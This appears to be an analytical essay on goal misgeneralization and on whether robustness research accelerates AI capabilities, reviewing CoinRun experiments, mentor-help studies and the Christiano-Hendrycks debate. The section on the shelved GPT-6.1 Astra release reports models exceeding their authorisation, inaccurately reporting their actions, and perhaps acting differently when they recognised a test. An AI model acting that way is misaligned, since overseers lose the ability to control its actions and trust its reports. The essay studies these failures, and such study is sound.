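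Varying the coin's position in training largely removed the problem. When just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for it much more often in the test, and more variation helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. The ordinary levels already varied in other ways, and Shah and colleagues drew on almost 100 million of them for training, but neither the variety nor the number could help while every coin was at the end.

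A little variation in training isn't always enough to keep an agent from learning the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the upper right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. They also tried placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, but agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

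The CoinRun remedy counts against premise 3, which holds that robustness research yields little that is separate from general capability. The agent already did well on familiar levels, and the remedy changed where it went when the coin moved. But the remedy was broader data, which developers also collect for other reasons. They might fix many wrong goals that way without noticing, though not those that depend on a variation they failed to anticipate.

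### When better generalization does more harm

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that methods which usually improve generalization may do nothing for goal misgeneralization, or may make it worse. They consider an agent that plans using two learned models:

1. A transition model predicts what state of the world each action leads to.
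2. A reward model scores the predicted states.
3. The agent chooses the plan with the best total score.

Improving the transition model should make the agent more competent in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions make the agent's plans more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

A simple calculation shows when this would matter. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent achieves its goal, and $m$ the chance that the goal is wrong. Achieving the right goal is worth $G$, achieving a wrong one costs $L$, and a failed attempt costs $C$. The expected value is

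$$V = p\,\big[(1-m)\,G - m\,L\big] - (1-p)\,C$$

so greater competence, meaning a higher $p$, does harm when

$$m\,L > (1-m)\,G + C$$

For example, let $m$ be 5%, $G$ be 10 and $C$ be 2. If pursuing a wrong goal does 20 units of harm, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the expected value from 3.25 to 7.45. If it does 1,000 units of harm, the same improvement lowers the expected value from about −21 to −37. In CoinRun, running to the wall does no harm beyond missing the coin, so greater competence wouldn't make the outcome worse.

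Shah and colleagues give experimental evidence that competent failure can be worse than incompetent failure. In a three-dimensional game, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training it often had a partner that visited them correctly, and it learned to follow. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that took a bad order. The agent followed it past obstacles and collected repeated penalties, although its inputs included its past rewards. It scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Doing nothing or moving randomly usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, so the confused agent did less damage than the one that competently followed a bad partner.

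In another of their games, the agent's growing skill caused the distribution shift. The agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While it was still unskilled, getting better at chopping always earned it more reward. Once it was good enough, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version of the game where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the loss was permanent.

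The weak point of Ngo and colleagues' argument is its assumption that a method makes an agent more competent without changing its goal, when real methods may change both. Broader data gave the CoinRun agent a better goal, which lowers $m$, and a language model that learns more about the world also learns more about what people value. The argument therefore applies best to methods that only keep a system competent in unfamiliar conditions, such as one that lets a robot see in fog. It also matters more for agents than for a classifier such as the pneumonia detector, which can't make plans.

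Where the argument applies, it makes the charge against robustness research more serious, because a method could make a system more capable without making it safer, and could even make it less safe. But the argument also gives a reason to study goals separately, because work that lowers $m$ becomes more valuable as $p$ rises.

### Objections to the distinction

The two failures can be hard to tell apart. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) gives the example of a tumour detector that learned to treat rulers in the picture as a sign of cancer. One could describe it as competently pursuing the goal "find rulers", or as bad at finding tumours. Shah and colleagues choose the first description, and also say that the pneumonia detector can be seen as having the goal of identifying the hospital.

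Researchers don't always apply the labels consistently. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents an agent that learned to reach a goal square without touching lava as an example of goal misgeneralization. The goal and the lava didn't move during training, and when either was moved, the agent got stuck. Shah and colleagues classify getting stuck as capability misgeneralization.

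For classifiers, the objection is largely right, since almost any consistent error can be described as success at some other task. The distinction is more useful for agents because we can use it to predict whether more skill would reduce the harm. A practical check is to compare the agent with one that moves at random. An agent that reliably does worse than chance must be using some of its abilities. The agent that followed a bad partner did worse than chance reliably, so its case is clear, though some others will be borderline.

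Hadshar also suggests that developers are unlikely to release a system whose wrong goal ruins its performance. That is reassuring only if the poor performance appears before release, but the CoinRun agent did well in every level that resembled its training.

A separate objection is that the evidence is thin. Hadshar judged it weak in 2023 because the examples came from demonstrations, some with crude differences between training and test, and none had caused known harm in the real world. Researchers could also see only what a system did, so they couldn't show that it had learned a goal at all. Her review drew on published work and on interviews with six researchers who study existential risk from AI. None of the six was a sceptic, so her judgement can't be attributed to sceptical interviewees.

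She was right that the demonstrations don't show how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues say much the same about their own examples, many of which they designed to fail. But a few clear cases are enough to prove that correct feedback doesn't guarantee the intended goal. Whether the agent "really" has a goal also matters less than it may seem, since an owner who loses a vase cares about what the robot does. And some newer methods don't rely on behaviour alone. The agent in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* was a decision tree, a list of explicit yes-or-no tests, so its developers could read the faulty rule before they moved the lava, though large neural networks are much harder to read.

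Ren and colleagues raise a broader objection in *Safetywashing*, which found that many safety benchmarks mostly track capability. They distrust distinctions between safety and capability that are argued for but not measured. Langosco and colleagues did measure the two failures separately in CoinRun. As they varied the share of training levels with randomly placed coins, they counted how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end without the coin. But CoinRun is only one small game. To answer the objection properly, researchers would need to measure wrong-goal failures in many models and compare the results with general capability.

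### Whether stronger models misgeneralize goals less

A sufficiently intelligent agent could plausibly avoid this failure by noticing that its training fits both "get the coin" and "reach the wall", and then trying each or asking someone. An agent that can't reason this well may also be too limited to do great harm.

An agent that notices the ambiguity must also act to resolve it in the way people want. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that scheduled restaurant meals for its user before the COVID-19 pandemic and learned the goal of booking restaurants. During the pandemic, it might know that she preferred video calls and still try to persuade her to eat at a restaurant, and a more capable assistant would be better at persuading her.

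*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that capability alone can't rule out an agent pursuing the wrong goal. If an unintended goal fits the training as well as the intended one, an agent that pursues the unintended goal well everywhere will do perfectly in training, then fail where the two goals sharply conflict. If a training procedure can produce any capable agent that performs best in training, it can produce this one. The proof doesn't show how likely that is.

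Direct evidence on this question is harder to find. In 2022, Shah and colleagues called for research on how goal misgeneralization changes with scale. More recently, Plaut wrote that he knew of no systematic study of it in language models. One obstacle is that outsiders rarely know what a language model's training data contained.

Plaut also wrote that, to his knowledge, researchers had demonstrated the failure only in video games, but Shah and colleagues had one example from a language model. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown letters, each with questions about the letters' values before the answer. Given 6 + 2, Gopher output "What's 6?" before the answer. It had learned to include at least one question, although its instructions were to answer once all the values were known. A leading model of 2026 would probably answer 8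 immediately, so some wrong goals are likely to disappear with scale. However, a redundant question is easy to recognise as a mistake, and the worrying cases are the ones that neither the model nor the developer would detect.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a larger experiment, which trained agents in more than 100 ways and tested each in over 250 unfamiliar environments to see whether one can predict from an agent's training which goal it will pursue. This is closer to the measurement that Ren and colleagues' objection calls for, although results from game-playing agents can't establish how the largest language models behave.

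### Asking for help

If an agent can't work out which goal was intended, it could ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in the game CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and another, the expert, with the coin in random places. On levels where the coin had been moved, the first agent could let the expert choose its next move. They compared rules for when to ask by measuring how often the agent got the coin for a given share of moves handed to the expert.

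Five of the rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next move. One had the agent ask for help when even its most probable move had a low probability. All five worked better than never asking, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector, to flag unfamiliar observations. It did better than the uncertainty rules, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw picture.

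Yet asking the expert for help at random moments clearly beat the uncertainty rules and did about as well as the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests came earlier in the level, while the expert could still steer the agent to the coin.

To find out how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules on the test levels, which a real developer couldn't do. Both did far better than any other rule. The one that was given the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other was given only the ordinary agent's internal features, and it asked less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). It seemed to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal features probably don't represent the coin at all, in which case no detector that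 relies on them could detect that the coin had moved.

This also makes CoinRun a less clear example than it first appears. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that a little tuning be enough to make the network collect coins, and it might not be enough if the network barely detects the coin.

In a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut co-wrote and describes in his research agenda, the expert kept control for the rest of the level. The best rule was to ask with a small fixed probability at every step, and the second best was to ask when the most probable move had a low probability. More sophisticated detectors, including SVDD and an ensemble method, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

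The two studies use "random" differently. Asking with a fixed probability at every step was the random baseline in 2024 and one of the successful methods in 2026. The rule based on the most probable move did worse than fixed-probability asking in both studies, but came much closer to the top in 2026. This may be because an expert that keeps control can go back for the coin, while the ordinary agent would start running to the right again as soon as it regained control.

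Asking at every step with probability $q$ works because it favors levels in which something has gone wrong. After $t$ steps, the chance that the agent has asked is

$$1-(1-q)^t$$

If $q$ is 1%, an agent that reaches the coin by luck after 30 steps has only a 26% chance of having asked for help by then, while one that has spent 500 steps, most of them at the wall, has a 99% chance. Plaut concedes that this works only because reaching the wall is harmless. If the wall killed the agent, most of the requests would come too late.

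Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection may still be largely separate from general capability, but these results show that it can also be of little use. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than OOD detectors usually face.

Plaut also describes a theoretical result for agents that ask a mentor for help when a situation is unlike anything they have seen. Under certain assumptions, such an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. One assumption is that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, which the CoinRun detectors failed to do. Plaut accepts that an agent already pursuing a wrong goal might avoid asking, so he intends the method as part of training, not as a way to catch such agents afterwards.

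Language models can also stop when they are unsure. In another study that Plaut describes, he and colleagues gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving tools, and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 3. Compared with the usual instructions, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by 0.03. By these scores, the models became safer without becoming more useful, which again counts against premise 3. But the study didn't test whether a general reminder to be safe would have worked as well, and its tasks weren't designed to reveal wrong goals.

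### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately report its actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had also improved at completing complex tasks. This resembles the combination Ngo and colleagues warn about, in which greater skill makes an unwanted tendency more serious.

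The overstepping may instead be misspecification, in which a model learns exactly what its training encouraged. Goal misgeneralization would require that the training feedback correctly discouraged overstepping and that the model overstepped anyway in a new kind of situation. OpenAI also wanted the model to stop giving up on tasks too early, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within scope. If the feedback rewarded finished tasks more than it penalised overstepping, the model may have learned to overstep from the feedback itself.

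The model may instead have misjudged what it was allowed to do, which would be a failure of competence. Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra give some reason to doubt this. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, for instance because the action seemed harmless. But those tests used simulated targets and left out OpenAI's standard safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

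OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause when it announced the decision. It would help to check whether GPT-6.1 Astra also overstepped on tasks like those in its training. If it did, distribution shift would not be the main explanation.

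## How much robustness work speeds up AI, and whether that counts against it

If OpenAI had known how to stop GPT-6.1 Astra from exceeding its authorisation, it would probably have released the model in October 2026 as planned. Safety research that solved the problem would therefore have brought a more capable system to market sooner. Whether safety researchers should worry about side effects like this depends on how large they are and what the research achieves.

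Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks debated this in January 2023, in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in the interview that capabilities research and alignment research (work on getting AI to do what people intend) were "almost the same thing", because progress on each had helped the other.

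Christiano agreed that a smarter system is less likely to crash a car or start a war by misreading a situation. But he worried most about systems that try to cause harm, and he thought work on that problem should be judged by how safe AI is when it reaches a given level of capability. Weak systems can't kill everyone, so replacing them with stronger ones sooner doesn't make anyone safer. His test is close to $D$, the safety gain beyond what higher capability would predict.

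### Commercial value and general capability

Christiano gave robustness and RLHF as examples of safety work that also makes AI more useful. He thought avoiding such work would be a bad idea, because researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety in exchange for small delays. Hendrycks replied that most research on adversarial robustness and anomaly detection improves safety without improving ordinary accuracy. Christiano answered that unreliability keeps AI out of many applications, so any robustness work that succeeds in practice makes products more valuable.

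Hendrycks accepted this but distinguished commercial value from general capability, meaning broadly useful abilities such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficient learning. If adversarial robustness research ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, he wrote, capabilities researchers would take it up in large numbers and safety researchers should move to something else. He also accepted that companies are more likely to deploy systems they consider safe, which could bring dangerous AI sooner, but he thought this effect was very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly. He added that the same worry would count against any public discussion of AI risk, since that could also attract investment.

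Both can be right, because Christiano was talking about products and Hendrycks about models. A car that still recognises a stop sign with stickers on it is easier to sell, even if it is no better at recognising clean signs. They disagree about how much the extra sales would speed up the development of stronger models, but neither estimated it. Christiano's claim applies only to robustness work that succeeds in practice. Most of the special algorithms in DomainBed did not beat ordinary training, so they probably did little for either sales or safety.

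They had a similar disagreement about truthfulness. When Hendrycks wrote that research on honesty had no capabilities externalities so far, Christiano replied that confident false statements were a major obstacle to commercial use. Hendrycks then distinguished honesty from truthfulness, which he divided into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (reporting them with appropriate confidence) and honesty (reporting them as the model represents them internally). He counted only the last two as safety goals. The same division applies to distribution shift. At a new hospital, a medical model could be more accurate by diagnosing patients correctly or better calibrated by reporting low confidence, and the hospital would pay for either improvement.

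### Christiano's estimate of under 1%

Christiano estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored capabilities externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He called this a rough argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn. It has two steps:

1. Adding 10% more people to capabilities research would speed up progress by perhaps 3%, because researchers crowd each other and because progress also depends heavily on computing power.
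2. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed up progress, so their effect would be smaller still.

The second step doesn't say how much smaller. Let $s$ be the capability progress from an hour of safety work, as a share of the progress from an hour of capabilities work. The speed-up is then roughly

$$3\% \times s$$

and stays below 1% if $s$ is less than about a third. That seems plausible for an average safety researcher. If progress ran 1% faster for ten years, AI would reach the level it would otherwise have reached at the end of that period about 36 days early. Robustness would account for only part of this, and research on distribution shift for less. Christiano didn't estimate either separately.

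But a few methods can contribute far more than the average. Most robustness methods do nothing for general capability, but DoReMi roughly halved the computation needed to reach a given accuracy compared with the default mixture of training text. The total could exceed 1% if a few such methods spread widely and nobody else would have found them soon.

Another commenter in the thread argued that safety researchers supply some of the most valuable ideas, because they are unusually willing to imagine very advanced AI and look for designs more interesting than a larger network. The commenter's main example was Christiano's own early work on human feedback. If the commenter is right, $s$ could be greater than 1 for some researchers.

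Christiano replied that safety researchers do have many such ideas, but so do capabilities researchers, and most of the ideas are irrelevant to progress. In his view, the field consistently overvalued clever ideas compared with spending more money on larger models. He thought almost all the speedup from people concerned about safety had come from correcting this mistake, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. They had corrected it deliberately, so the speedup wasn't a by-product of safety research.

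The evidence on image models mostly supports Christiano's view. Broad data and pretraining improved robustness far more than special algorithms did, and OpenAI built CLIP without those algorithms. His view of RLHF is easier to dispute.

### Whether others would have developed RLHF anyway

Hendrycks argued that OpenAI's InstructGPT, which an alignment team had trained with RLHF, led to ChatGPT far earlier than it would otherwise have appeared. ChatGPT made Google more competitive and drew billions of dollars into AI. Christiano attributed much of the excitement to OpenAI's decision to offer ChatGPT free to the public. He said Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research with almost no publicity.

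Altman's account gives Christiano some support. In the interview, he said that developers had access to the underlying model for about ten months before ChatGPT came out, and that OpenAI had expected one of them to build a chat product. However, a comment under the transcript points out that OpenAI had long prohibited most interesting uses of chatbots. The lack of a rival product is therefore weak evidence about how much the training method mattered.

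In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important to revenue because imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good answers, worked nearly as well. He thought others would have developed RLHF by the time it mattered more. A commenter objected that RLHF is much more flexible than imitation. Responding to the suggestion that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, the commenter said this was poor evidence that others would have developed RLHF anyway, because Schulman was himself motivated by safety.

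In another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the writer concedes that most of the research that followed RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only later. The writer had expected methods such as debate, in which models argue for opposing answers, to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than the methods turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited and worked on other things. This weakens the case that the early work was necessary for safety, even if it did little to speed up AI.

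The argument that others would have developed the method anyway is stronger for the robustness methods that spread than for RLHF, which is not a robustness method. ARC competitors independently developed something very close to test-time training, and researchers had averaged network weights for decades.

### Small accelerations that compound

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano, rejects the general argument that someone else would soon have done the same work, because few researchers worked at the cutting edge of AI and even a simple idea could go unused for years. Its example is asking a model to write out intermediate steps. A small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about this for a few years before it became widely known and companies began training models to do it.

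The post also argues that small accelerations would add up if every safety researcher excused their own. This is a fair warning to individuals, but it doesn't affect Christiano's estimate, which covers all safety researchers together.

Its other argument is that progress compounds, so a small gain early on could bring dangerous AI much sooner. A commenter pointed out that this is false for the exponential growth the post describes. If capability is $C(t) = C_0 e^{kt}$ and a discovery multiplies it by $1+\varepsilon$, AI reaches any later level sooner by

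$$\frac{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}{k}$$

If capability doubles every year, a 1% gain saves about five days no matter when the discovery happens. The gap in capability grows over time, but capability is also growing faster by then, so the gap in days stays the same.

Early gains would matter more if growth were faster than exponential, as another commenter suggested. Growth might be that fast if AI systems did more and more of the research. Suppose that growth is proportional to the square of capability, so that capability would become infinite at some date. A 1% gain would then bring that date forward by about 1% of the remaining time. That is less than four days if one year remains, and still only about 36 days if ten years remain.

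The post's writers replied with an example. If a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment that grows by 20% a year, the investment reaches about $12.4 billion after ten years. But if all other investment in AI grows at the same rate, the discovery's share of the total doesn't change.

Other forum posts were still linking to the post in September 2025 and March 2026. Like Christiano's estimate, it is about safety research in general rather than distribution shift in particular. The 2026 study of AI agents' reliability by Rabanser and colleagues is closer to the subject, but they didn't estimate how much such work speeds up development.

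### Ten units of safety for one of capability

Even a small acceleration could be too high a price for a small gain in safety. Christiano therefore proposed judging a project by

$$V = S - X A$$

where $S$ is its safety progress, $A$ is how much it accelerates capabilities, and $X$ is how many units of safety progress are worth giving up to avoid one unit of acceleration. A unit of either is an advance that takes about the same amount of labour to make. He preferred a project with ten units of safety and one of capability to a project with one unit of safety and none of capability. By the formula, the first is better if

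$$10 - X > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad X < 9$$

If $X$ is 2, the first project is worth 8 and the second is worth 1. If $X$ is 20, the first is worth −10, so doing nothing would be better.

Christiano didn't give a value for $X$, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. Suppose the world produces 90 units of capability and 10 of safety each year, and acceleration does harm only by leaving less time for safety research before dangerous AI arrives. One extra unit of capability makes dangerous AI arrive 1/90 of a year sooner. Safety researchers would have produced 10/90 of a unit of safety in that time, so $X$ is about 0.11.

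Each unit of acceleration would have to do about 80 times as much damage as in this model for the total to reach 9. The true damage is probably higher than 0.11, because governments also lose time to prepare and because safety research may be most productive shortly before dangerous systems arrive. But these effects would have to be very large to make it 80 times higher.

The ten units of safety are easier to question. If larger models would have brought a share $f$ of that gain anyway, the first project is better only if

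$$10(1-f) - X > 1$$

| Share of the gain that scaling would have brought | First project is better if $X$ is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 90% or more | no positive value |

This assumes that scaling alone would not have provided the second project's single unit. With $X$ at 0.11, the first project is better unless scaling alone would have provided more than about 89% of the first project's benefit. So for robustness research, how much scaling will fix anyway could matter more than how much the research speeds up AI.

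### A rule against capabilities externalities

Hendrycks agreed that the aim was a better ratio of safety to capabilities, but he didn't want researchers to make decisions by estimating it. He drew on a distinction from ethics between what makes an action right and how people should choose what to do. Because researchers face competition, strong incentives to build more capable models and a temptation to rationalise, he thought they should aim for minimal externalities and measure whether they had succeeded.

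An invented example shows how such a rule could help. A team believes that its project will bring ten units of safety and one of capability, but the true figures are three and two. If $X$ is 2, the team expects a value of 8 and gets −1. The rule would have led the team to choose a better project, one with one unit of safety and no capability.

Christiano objected that avoiding all such work indefinitely would mean never making many of the easiest safety gains. He had more sympathy for a narrower rule against building larger models, or otherwise advancing capabilities, to study safety problems sooner. That work accelerates AI more, and researchers can usually do the same safety research later, when the larger models exist anyway. The narrower rule would permit nearly all robustness research, since a team studying X-rays from a new hospital doesn't need to build a stronger general model.

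*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* takes a position between the two. It argues that researchers should do work that advances capabilities only if they have overwhelming evidence that it helps alignment, because such work brings money and prestige and because one group can go ahead without anyone else's agreement. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind reported nearly opposite incentives, including social pressure to work on safety rather than capabilities. The post's concern about incentives may apply better to robustness researchers at universities, who can publish a paper by raising an accuracy score.

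The strict rule is also harder to apply than it seems, because a method such as group DRO can pass a test for externalities and still help make general training cheaper years later. It could exclude useful remedies, such as the broader training data that corrected the CoinRun agent's goal. The rule makes most sense for choosing between projects with similar safety benefits. If one project would improve safety much more than the alternatives, ruling it out over a small externality is hard to justify, unless the team's estimates are as unreliable as Hendrycks feared.

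### Leaving to scaling what scaling will fix

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues give a different reason to avoid some robustness research, which is that scaling will make it unnecessary. They start from the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that as computing power becomes cheaper, methods that make good use of more of it overtake methods tuned to a fixed amount. They apply this to safety as follows:

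1. More computing power makes models more capable.
2. If a safety property rises closely with capability, future models will probably have more of it, even if current models do badly.
3. Safety researchers have limited time and money.
4. They should therefore work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow.

To support this, Ren and colleagues also compared benchmark scores with the computation used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. The correlation was 86.1% for ANLI, the inference questions written to fool earlier models, and 69.2% for AdvGLUE, the altered language tasks. For the three sets of jailbreaks, it was between −9.2% and −22.5%. By this argument, safety researchers should work on jailbreaks and leave the first two benchmarks to improve with scale.

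The recommendation could also change as methods improve. If a new technique made resistance to attacks increase with scale, Ren and colleagues would count that as a success and advise researchers to work on other problems. Adversarial training might eventually become such a technique, since larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to learn the same resistance.

One problem with waiting for scaling to fix a failure is that people use the systems in the meantime. If a failure injures 100 people a year and scaling will remove it in four years, a one-year project that then halves the injuries prevents 150 of them. If scaling removes the failure within a year, the project prevents none. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from 0.50% to 62.7% within six months shows how soon progress can make a slow project pointless. But hospitals and carmakers don't replace their systems every six months, and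 many use small models, which may keep a weakness long after the largest models have lost it.

How much this matters depends on the researcher's aim. Christiano described the risks from ordinary AI errors as significant but mostly not catastrophic. Someone trying to prevent human extinction could accept the allocation argument and leave harms like the 150 injuries for others to address, but a medical device maker could not.

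It is also hard to know what scaling will fix, because a rank correlation shows whether more capable models do better, but not how much better. At the rate of improvement in the earlier example of driving systems in fog, the best system would need another 160 points of capability to go from avoiding 15% of obstacles to avoiding 95%.

Because of this uncertainty, a problem can deserve work even if scaling will probably solve it. Let $p$ be the probability that scaling solves it in time, $B$ the benefit of solving it if scaling doesn't, and $b$ the benefit of working on a problem that will certainly persist. The uncertain problem is the better choice when

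$$(1-p)\,B > b$$

If $B$ is 10 and $b$ is 3, this holds until $p$ reaches 70%. Waiting for more evidence is reasonable when researchers could solve the problem quickly later, but it is riskier when the work takes years.

Companies already pay to fix failures that customers notice, which strengthens the case for leaving those fixes to them. This reasoning doesn't apply to rare failures, or to failures that mainly harm people who aren't customers.

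*When is AI safety research harmful* describes how fixing the noticeable failures could even do harm. A house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies would not be profitable, so nobody would sell it. Suppose the robot kills two people per million hours of use, research halves this rate, and customers then buy the robot and use it for ten million hours. The robot is safer per hour, but it kills ten people who would have lived if it had stayed off the market.

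The same could happen with a much more powerful system. Its developers may underestimate the danger to themselves, or judge it correctly and ignore the far larger danger to everyone else. If ordinary unreliability keeps the system off the market, robustness research that fixes it could lead them to release the system while it still has a rarer and more serious fault, such as a wrong goal.
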